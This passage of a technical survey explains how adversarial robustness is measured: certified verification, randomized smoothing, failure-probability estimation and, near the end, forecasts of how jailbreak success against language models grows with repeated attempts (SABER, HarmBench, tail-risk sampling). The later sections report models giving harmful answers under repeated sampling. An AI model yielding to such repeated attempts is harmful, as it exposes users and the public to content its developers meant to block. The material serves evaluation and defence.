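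The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel. Results were weaker for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The competition used two vision transformers with only two or three layers, and limited changes to the CIFAR-10 images to 1/255. The benchmark's designers left out images that were easy to certify or that PGD could attack successfully, and α,β-CROWN certified 123 of the remaining 200. No verifier proved any of the 45 properties for networks that read traffic signs, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

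Kaulen also used α,β-CROWN to test six networks that had gone through certified training, which makes a network easier to verify. Each network was tested on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, the upper bound on robust accuracy counts both certified and undecided images, assuming that the verifier settled all the others.

| Images and L-infinity limit | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
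|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

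At 8/255, the range is so narrow that we know the robust accuracy of these networks almost exactly. At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust. Ranking models by certified accuracy alone can therefore place a model higher because it is easier to verify.

Certified training also lowers accuracy substantially. Ladner and colleagues describe these networks as state of the art for certified robustness, but at 8/255 the better one classifies only 57.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The top model on RobustBench classifies 73.71% correctly under attack at the same limit. That figure is only an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy, but the true value would have to be more than 16 points lower for the certified network to be more robust.

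### Errors in verifiers

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that produced it. VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Claiming a counterexample without producing a valid one counts as an incorrect answer. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 of these penalties, and α,β-CROWN received one.

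False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, because the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier called ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than α,β-CROWN did. Nobody found a counterexample to any of these proofs, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which PGD found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check.

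Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact real arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds at every step. For an input very close to a boundary between classes, the program's output can therefore differ from what was proved.

### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers have to follow a calculation through every layer, which becomes harder as networks grow. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this by certifying a smoothed version of the network instead. The smoothed model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common class. Earlier papers had proposed smoothing but proved weaker guarantees.

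Suppose the network gives the winning class on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed model gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 norm below:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the flat-boundary formula for errors in noise. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

To see why, consider a perturbation d, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. We know the vote share before the shift but nothing else about the network, so we have to assume the network for which the shift does the most damage. This turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to d. Its vote share after the shift is:

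Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖₂/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 could reduce the vote share from 90% to about 75%, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to half. In the flat-boundary formula, R is the distance to the nearest error, but the formula is only an approximation for an ordinary network. For the smoothed model, the nearest error is guaranteed to be at least R away, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

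Nobody can test every noisy copy, so p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the likely winner.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it in place of p to calculate R. Otherwise, give no certificate.

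In the best case, all 100,000 copies agree. The chance of this is p^100,000, which is below 0.1% unless p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. At that value of p, R is about 3.8σ. No image can get a larger radius from this procedure, even if the network gives the same answer everywhere. A million copies would raise the maximum only to about 4.3σ, and 10,000 would lower it to 3.2σ.

The certificate covers every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented, but it has a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image. It covers only the smoothed model, not the underlying network, which may have an adversarial example right next to the image in a region so small that it hardly affects the vote.

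A real system can only approximate the smoothed model. It takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the radius can bring the vote close to half, which makes the system abstain most of the time. Without any attack, their ImageNet model abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

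### How large the certified changes are

The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results for 500 ImageNet photographs, with the best noise level for each radius. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. The last column converts the radius into steps on the 255-step brightness scale, assuming the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in the photograph.

| L2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Even change, in brightness steps |
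|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 |

More noise makes larger radii possible but also makes the photographs harder to recognise, so accuracy falls.

The last column suggests a limit that depends on the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote share alone can't certify any perturbation longer than R. Changing each of an image's n pixel values by the same amount a gives an L2 norm of a√n, so smoothing with Gaussian noise can't certify an L-infinity limit above R/√n. For these photographs, √n is 388. With σ = 1 and 100,000 copies in full agreement, R/√n is 3.8/388, or about 2.5 brightness steps. RobustBench tests ImageNet models at 4 steps, so this procedure couldn't certify any photograph at that size.

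In reply to a related worry, Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image has twice as many pixels along each side, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can be twice as large. The L2 radius and √n then both double, so the L-infinity limit stays the same.

More recent methods place a denoiser in front of the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to handle heavy noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors. This raised the best certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at an L2 radius of 1.25. The perturbations that fooled ordinary digit networks in 2013 had an average L2 norm of about 1.6, so these certificates cover changes of a similar size.

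Progress on photographs has been slower. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that smoothing still certifies robustness only to small changes and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to ease this trade-off by letting the amount of noise vary from image to image. Certifying a single ImageNet photograph this way takes a lot of computation, because each of 10,000 noisy copies passes through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million.

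### Guarantees for a population of inputs

Each of these certificates applies to a single input. To draw conclusions about new inputs, a tester has to treat the test set as a sample. If a verifier certifies 350 out of 1,000 randomly drawn images, then with 95% confidence it could certify between about 32% and 38% of all images from the same source.

In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) aim for a guarantee about the whole population of inputs without certifying any single input. They define risk as the chance that the model classifies a randomly drawn input correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it. An attack such as PGD has settings, including the number and size of its steps, and the attacker may choose any combination from a finite list. The researchers start by assuming that at least one combination gives a risk above a threshold α, and they declare the model safe only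 if the data make this assumption implausible.

For each combination, the tester attacks n images that played no part in training and records the share r that the attack fools. The p-value, which measures how compatible this result is with a risk above α, is the smaller of two numbers:

exp(−n × [r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))])

2.718 × P(at most nr successes in n trials, each with probability α)

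Feng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images and a risk threshold of 10%, and passed a model only if the largest p-value across all the combinations was at most 0.05. If the most successful combination fools the model on 75 images, its p-value is about 0.01 and the model passes. If it fools the model on 90, its p-value is about 0.43 and the model fails, even though 9% is below the threshold. Because each combination requires a new round of attacks, Feng and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for the largest p-value instead of trying every combination.

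The result, called "provably safe certification", guarantees much less than its name suggests because it covers only one named attack, in one norm, at one perturbation size and with the listed settings. A model could pass the test for PGD and still fail on every image under another attack. Several of the defences that Uesato and colleagues broke might have done so. The result therefore concerns accuracy under a specific attack, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy, not a lower bound. The definition of risk also ignores inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack, so a model that is always wrong would pass.

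Mu and Lim also use a hypothesis test to obtain a guarantee that goes beyond single inputs. Their guarantee concerns the chance of failure under random perturbations, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

### Certifying language models

Robustness proofs for language tasks have so far dealt mainly with classifiers rather than models that generate text. Ladner and colleagues cite work on certifying text classifiers against word substitutions and deletions. Their competition includes one language benchmark, safeNLP, with two tiny networks of about 4,000 parameters each. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical questions.

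A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, here reduced to 30. The networks take these embeddings as input. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the resulting embeddings. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The two best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, with proofs for 418 and counterexamples for 662.

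These proofs cover every point in the box, but an attacker chooses sentences, and a new rewording may have an embedding outside the box, where the proofs don't apply. Conversely, a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also don't cover Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the network being verified.

Hai Duong and colleagues' *ZonoGPT* (2026) works towards verifying GPT models. But even a verifier that could handle these models would need a precise description of the allowed inputs and the acceptable answers, and nobody has either for jailbreaks.

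## How likely is a model to fail under random perturbations?

Failure probability measures how often a model would fail if the changes to an image came from a noisy sensor rather than an attacker. A single adversarial example shows only that the model can fail near that image. Many later papers report the complement of failure probability, the probability that the model still gives the right answer, and call it probabilistic robustness.

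### From a yes-or-no answer to a probability

Webb and colleagues define failure probability using a score s(x), which is zero or more exactly when the model fails, and a distribution p(x) over perturbed inputs:

failure probability = P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx

The indicator 1[s(x) ≥ 0] is 1 where the model fails and 0 elsewhere, so the integral adds up the probability of all the failing inputs. For an image classifier, s(x) is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right class. If the right class is "cat" with a logit of 4, and the highest wrong class is "dog" with 2.5, then s(x) is −1.5. The tester chooses p, which need not be uniform and might give more weight to the kinds of noise a particular camera produces.

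Webb and colleagues see two drawbacks in asking only whether a failure exists. Once someone finds a counterexample, the answer is the same for a model that fails on a trillionth of perturbations and one that fails on half of them. If there is no counterexample, proving that may take too much computation for a large network. They give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. It will almost certainly fail in some cases, but its manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. They add that most applications can tolerate some risk.

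Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, make a similar case for systems that nobody is attacking. They consider it acceptable for a network to fail on an input that is very unlikely to occur. They also object that checking robustness around a few chosen inputs guarantees nothing about the rest. They therefore call a network robust if, for a random pair of nearby inputs, the outputs are also close with probability at least 1 − ε.

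### Why plain sampling breaks down

One way to estimate a failure probability is to draw n random perturbations and count the failures. If the true probability is P, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − P)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when P is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who has seen no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence only that P is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting operations with no complications. After a million perturbations without a failure, the upper bound on P is three in a million. Lowering it to one in a billion takes three billion perturbations without a failure.

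Estimating a small probability takes even more samples. The number of failures in n trials averages nP and has a standard deviation of about √(nP), so the relative error is about 1/√(nP). For an error of 10%, the tester needs about 100 failures, which takes about 100/P samples. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. If P is 10⁻⁹, the tester needs 10¹¹ samples. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour to run 5 million samples through a network with 2 million parameters. At that speed, 10¹¹ samples would take more than two years for a single image.

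### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues avoid this by adapting adaptive multi-level splitting, a method for rare events whose basic idea dates from 1951. It breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. To fail, an input has to reach s = 0, and on the way there it has to pass lower levels L₁, L₂ and so on. The failure probability is the product of the chances of passing each level after reaching the one before:

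P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last level before 0)

With 10,000 samples and a fraction of 0.1, the procedure is:

1. Draw 10,000 perturbed inputs from p.
2. Calculate s for each and rank them, with those closest to failure at the top.
3. Set the new level at the score of the 1,000th input. If that score is above zero, set the level at zero instead.
4. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of inputs that reach the level.
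5. If the level is zero, stop. Otherwise discard the inputs below it and draw 10,000 copies at random from the survivors.
6. Move each copy by many small random steps, then return to step 2.

Without step 6, the sample would consist of duplicates of the same 1,000 inputs. The moves follow the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a small random change to a copy. If p is uniform, it accepts the change when the new input is within the perturbation limit and at or above the current level, and otherwise leaves the copy unchanged. For other distributions, it also sometimes rejects a change that leads to a less likely input. After enough repetitions, the copies are spread over the whole region above the level in proportion to p.

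Suppose the top tenth of the first sample scores at least −6.2. The running estimate becomes 0.1, and the copies spread out over the inputs that score −6.2 or more. If the top tenth of these score at least −5.1, the estimate becomes 0.01. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes nine levels, since 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. The last fraction is usually larger than 0.1. For a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, it would be 0.2, after three levels of 0.1.

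With 1,000 moves per copy, nine levels require eight rounds of moves, or about 80 million runs of the network. Plain sampling needs over 1,000 times as many runs for similar precision. A fraction of 0.1 estimated from 10,000 independent samples has a relative error of 3%, and nine such errors combine to about 9%. In practice the copies are not fully independent, so the real error is larger, but more moves per copy reduce it.

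### What "no failure found" means

If a model has no failures, the levels rise without ever reaching zero, and the procedure never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore set a threshold, P_min. The running estimate can only fall, so once it drops below P_min they stop and report zero. In one experiment they set P_min at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

A positive estimate is stronger evidence than an estimate of zero because it comes with failing inputs that anyone can check by running the model. An estimate of zero is only statistical evidence that the failure probability is below P_min, and even if it is, some inputs may still fail.

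The evidence also depends on whether the score rises towards the failures. For model A in the two-pixel example, the loss rises towards the failing patch from every side, so if s does too, the copies would close in on the patch in four levels. If the patch were surrounded by inputs with very low scores, hardly any copies would survive near it. They would gather where the score was higher, and the tester might report a failure probability of zero for a model that fails one time in 10,000. Webb and colleagues cite a proof that the estimate is unbiased, but the proof assumes perfect sampling at every level.

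### How well the estimates hold up

Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already settled 500 properties of this network, proving 328 and finding counterexamples to the other 172. Splitting gave the same answer for all 500. Plain sampling with 10 billion samples missed the counterexamples to eight of the 172 properties and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. By the rule above, plain sampling could have shown only that each of the eight failure probabilities was below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

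Next they measured the failure probability around individual images under uniform L-infinity noise. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes, while plain sampling with 5 billion samples took about 20 minutes. For the 2-million-parameter CIFAR-100 network, they could fit only 300 samples in memory at once, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. The two methods agreed wherever plain sampling found enough failures to give an estimate, but they had no way to check the splitting estimates for the rarest failures, where splitting is most useful.

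They also followed a digit classifier through certified training meant to protect it against L-infinity changes of up to 0.1. The network was already mostly robust to random noise of up to 0.1 before this training began. The training made failures rarer at 0.2, but at 0.3 they started to rise again after about 20 passes through the data, a difference that testing at a single noise level would have missed.

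In *SCARCE*, Wang and colleagues report a less favourable result for splitting. They tested a conventional version on 100 MNIST images, with settings from an earlier paper. A million random perturbations of each image gave an average failure probability of 0.40%, but splitting gave 0.96%. They blame a badly set threshold that counted inputs as failures too readily. The version Webb and colleagues use should avoid this fault, because it counts an input as a failure only if the model's answer has changed.

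*SCARCE* replaces the score s with a measure of how close an input is to known failures, calculated from a second network's representation of the image. The estimated failure rates averaged 0.402% to 0.403%, and the typical error for a single image was 400 to 500 times smaller than with conventional splitting. However, the tester needs a collection of failures to start with, which is a serious limitation if nobody has seen one yet. Plain sampling can also measure a failure rate as high as 0.4%, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method works for one-in-a-billion events.

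Zhao lists 15 papers from 2019 onwards that develop other estimators. Some use gradients to find failures faster, and some replace pixel noise with random rotations and shifts. For networks that output numbers rather than classes, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure that suggests a likely upper bound on the mean squared error under a given amount of noise.

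### Comparing models under random noise

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the failure probability of models trained with 13 methods, using 229 models and seven image datasets. The table shows four of the methods on CIFAR-10, all with the same network design. The noise changes each pixel by a uniformly random amount up to the stated limit. A limit of 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255.

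| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Still right, noise up to 0.03 | Still right, noise up to 0.10 | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 61.65% | 0% |
| Random noise added to images | 94.17% | 99.12% | 82.32% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 96.59% | 49.46% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 97.01% | 46.53% |

AT-PR is a form of adversarial training designed to reduce the probability of failure. It searches for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other failures, then trains on that example. This made it about five times as slow as ordinary PGD training.

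Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random noise "for free", and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. However, their noise figures exclude every image that a model gets wrong without noise. If those images stay wrong when noise is added, then at a noise level of 0.03 the ordinary network is right on about 92.6% of all images, the network trained on random noise on 93.3%, and the PGD-trained network on 83.5%. At 0.10 the PGD-trained network does best, with 81.0%, against 77.5% for the network trained on random noise and 58.5% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training is therefore a good choice for heavy noise, but under light noise it makes the network less accurate than ordinary training does.

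The averages also don't show how failures are distributed across images. The ordinary network keeps the right answer 97.64% of the time at 0.03, but its failure probability is above 1% for about one image in ten. Adversarial training reduces that share to about one in fifty.

### When nobody knows the distribution

All of these results depend on p. Testers rarely know the real distribution of disturbances, and uniform or Gaussian noise is usually chosen for convenience. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead search a permitted set of distributions for the one under which the model is least likely to be right, and report the probability of a right answer under it. This probability can't be higher than the probability under any other distribution in the set. If the set contains every distribution, including those that always produce the same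 perturbation, the result equals robust accuracy, because the worst distribution always produces the worst perturbation for each image.

They searched for this distribution by training a mixture of Gaussian distributions to produce perturbations that fool the model. They limited each pixel's change to 16/255 and counted only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. The table shows two of their CIFAR-10 networks.

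| Source of the perturbations | ResNet-18 still right | ResNet-50 still right |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% | 94.94% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% | 92.42% |
| Learned distribution | 76.29% | 86.84% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 0% |

ResNet-18 looks better than ResNet-50 under uniform and Gaussian noise but worse under the learned distribution, so the choice of the distribution p can change which model a tester would recommend.

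Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but their search may not find the worst distribution, just as an attack may not find the worst perturbation. In their results, ResNet-18 was right 76.27% of the time when the mixture could adapt to both the image and its label, and 64.88% of the time when it could adapt only to the label. The first mixture can do everything the second can, so a perfect search would have lowered the 76.27% to 64.88% or less. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst distribution, and here it was at least 11 percentage points too high.

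### Training for most perturbations

If random disturbances are the main concern, training against the worst case may be wasteful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them, in the hope of losing less ordinary accuracy. In PRBench's tests, a method of this type that focuses on the highest losses among random perturbations had 89.91% accuracy without noise. Its accuracy was 33.45% under 20-step PGD but 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the PGD figure greatly overstated its worst-case robustness.

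*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) modifies adversarial training to give less weight to the examples with the highest loss. The table compares this method with PGD training at the paper's largest noise scale, 0.2.

| Images and network | Training | Still right under noise | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 77.03% | 45.80% |
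| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Probabilistic | 80.62% | 32.53% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 58.99% | 24.04% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | Probabilistic | 67.12% | 17.26% |

On CIFAR-10, worst-case robustness falls by 13 points in exchange for a gain of less than 4, though Zhang and colleagues describe the loss as nominal. At a noise scale of 0.1, the gain is only 0.27 points. It is also unclear how much the weighting contributes. Each example gets a weight of e^(−β × loss), and with their suggested β of 0.001, the weights of examples with losses of 1 and 5 differ by only 0.4%. Removing the weights lowered the CIFAR-100 result in the table from 67.12% to 63.98%, but made almost no difference for a ResNet-18 on the same images.

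### An attacker does not sample at random

The main objection to failure probability is that an attacker has no reason to pick perturbations at random. For the linear classifier with 784 pixels discussed earlier, a single gradient step that changed every pixel by 0.1 lowered confidence in the right answer from 95% to 27%. If the changes had the same size but random signs, at least 686 of the 784 would have to lower that confidence to change the answer, and the chance of this is about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. That is slightly below e⁻²⁵⁰, the threshold in the digit experiment, so a tester using that threshold would report a failure probability of zero. Yet about 10¹²⁷ combinations of signs change the answer, and a single gradient step finds one of them.

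Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that noise in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the minimum distortion to change a linear classifier's answer, where d is the number of input dimensions. This explains the 28-fold difference described earlier. They proved that the relationship also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary is flat enough, and their estimates were accurate for several deep networks. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the result for linear classifiers to other kinds of random noise.

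Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search for the best perturbation, but only among combinations of m randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the minimum distortion, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, that is about 388 times the minimum if m is 1, but only 10 times if m is 1% of d. Even a limited search therefore removes most of the protection that a low failure probability seems to offer.

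Webb and colleagues accept this objection, writing that against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest failure may matter more than how common failures are, and that the failures may be too rare for their method to find. The concern is practical, since the ordinary network in PRBench kept the right answer 97.64% of the time under light noise but had no accuracy left under PGD.

Many failures have no attacker behind them. Sensors produce electronic noise, vibration blurs images, and parts wear out or drift as the temperature changes. These disturbances aren't chosen to exploit a model's weak points, so worst-case accuracy is of little help. A model can score 0% on that measure and still fail too rarely under random perturbations to matter. Engineers also already use failure probability to assess reliability. Zhao gives the example of a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system,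 which is rated by its probability of failing when needed. If a camera system processes ten images a second and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, it will fail on average about once every 28 hours. An engineer can compare that figure with a requirement, which isn't possible with a list of adversarial examples.

Failure probability is the better measure for wear and random faults, provided that p resembles the real disturbances. Uniform pixel noise, for example, is a poor model of a scratched lens, which damages the same part of every image. For a spam filter, a malware detector or any other system that someone profits from fooling, a low failure probability is no evidence of safety, and testers need attacks and certificates. A car's camera faces both rain and people who put stickers on signs, so it needs both kinds of test, and a good result in one can't make up for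 a bad result in the other.

Some attackers fall between these cases. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, by Wang and colleagues, mentions unsophisticated attackers who try random noise until the model fails. The failure probability is their chance of success on each attempt, and the danger depends on how many attempts they can make.

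## How does the chance of failure grow with repeated attempts?

If a model fails with probability p on each of N independent tries, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A one-in-a-million failure has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million tries and a 95% chance in three million. The 95% figure is the 3/n rule solved for n. Numbers of tries this large are realistic. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day.

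### Why one average misleads

The formula uses a single success rate p for every goal, but some harmful goals are much easier to reach than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time on half of the goals and never on the rest. Ten attempts at each goal will reach about 89% of the easier half and none of the others, or 45% overall, and no number of attempts can take the total above 50%. The formula, using the average success rate of p = 0.1, predicts 65% after ten attempts. For a given average, any spread in difficulty lowers the share of goals reached within N attempts (ASR@N), because extra attempts at an easy goal are mostly wasted.

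Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the spread in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five language models 313 undisguised harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each. The table compares these answers with a single answer produced by always picking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
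|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B answered a few of the requests harmfully straight away, but about a quarter of all the requests produced no harmful answer in 10,000 tries. Some of the measured growth in the chance of failure may come from the judge labeling harmless answers as harmful, since even rare errors add up over so many answers.

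### A formula for ASR@N

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for the variation between goals in their forecasts. Their method, SABER, gives each goal its own fixed success probability and assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The average probability is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, many of the probabilities are close to zero, so those goals are very hard to reach.

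Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the share of goals that the attacker has not reached after N attempts:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N)/Γ(a + b + N)]

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions, and for a whole number n it equals (n − 1)!. When N is large, the second ratio is close to N^−a, which leaves:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N^−a

The power law in N comes from the hardest goals. After N attempts, the goals not yet achieved are mostly those with a success probability per attempt below about 1/N. For small x, the share of goals with a success probability below x is proportional to x^a, so the share below 1/N is proportional to N^−a.

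Feng and colleagues use a = 0.4 and b = 4 in their simulations. The average success probability is then 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, but about 30% of goals have a probability below 1%, and 12% have one below 0.1%. Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is 10.14/6, or 1.69, and N^−0.4 is 0.063 for N = 1,000. The attacker has therefore not yet reached 0.063 × 1.69, or about 11%, of the goals. The table uses the exact formula instead of this approximation.

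| Attempts at each goal | ASR@N with a = 0.4, b = 4 | ASR@N if every goal had p = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 50 | 65.7% | 99.1% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | Over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | Over 99.99% |

Once the number of attempts is large, each tenfold increase leaves about 40% of the remaining goals unreached, because 10^−0.4 is 0.398. The approximation is slightly low at 50 attempts (64.7%) and meaningless at one attempt, where it gives a negative number. Feng and colleagues provide a correction for small N.

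To use SABER, a tester makes n attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the a and b that make those counts most likely. The version that worked best then starts from the measured ASR@n:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a

In the example, ASR@100 is 73.6%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.264 × 0.398 = 89.5%, compared with the exact value of 89.4%. Testing more goals helps more than making many attempts at each one. In a simulation of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of a was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

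### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful goals from the standard HarmBench collection. They used every combination of three automated attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, 12 in all. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at every goal to establish the true ASR@1000, then tried to predict it from 100 attempts drawn at random.

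Their baseline treats each goal's observed success rate as its true probability. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts counts as unreachable, while a goal with even one success has a predicted chance above 99.99% of being reached within 1,000 attempts. The baseline therefore predicts almost no growth beyond 100 attempts, and its predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average.

SABER's average error is listed as 1.66 points in the paper's abstract but 1.25 in its introduction. The abstract is right, because the errors listed for the 12 cases average 1.66. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 cases, and underestimating risk is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Its largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%.

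The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption that did not always hold. Feng and colleagues checked whether the observed counts were plausible under the fitted distribution, and three of the 12 cases failed at the 5% level, including the one with the worst miss. In the failing cases, goals tended to be reached either almost always or almost never.

The fitted curve also implies that the attack would achieve every goal with enough attempts. If it can never achieve a share u of the goals, ASR@N levels off at 1 − u instead of rising towards 100%. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that allows for this. But 100 attempts can rarely distinguish an impossible goal from one with a success probability of one in 10,000, since the second also shows no success 99% of the time. Testers may therefore have too little data to estimate where the curve levels off.

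Forecasts of how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given share of goals are less reliable than forecasts of the share reached after a given number of attempts. Feng and colleagues also estimate the number of attempts needed. Using 200 attempts per goal in three cases, they predicted that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts per goal, while the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are short extrapolations. In the Beta example, which extrapolates much further, going from the ASR@100 of 73.6% to 99% takes about 360,000 attempts per goal if a is 0.4 but about 1.15 million if a is 0.35.

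### Rankings that reverse

An attack that succeeds more often on a single attempt can succeed less often over many. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini using the same judge. The fitted distributions imply that the first attack succeeds on about 27% of single attempts and the second on about 15%. By 15 attempts the second had overtaken the first, and after 1,000 attempts the second had succeeded on 92.6% of the goals and the first on 75.2%.

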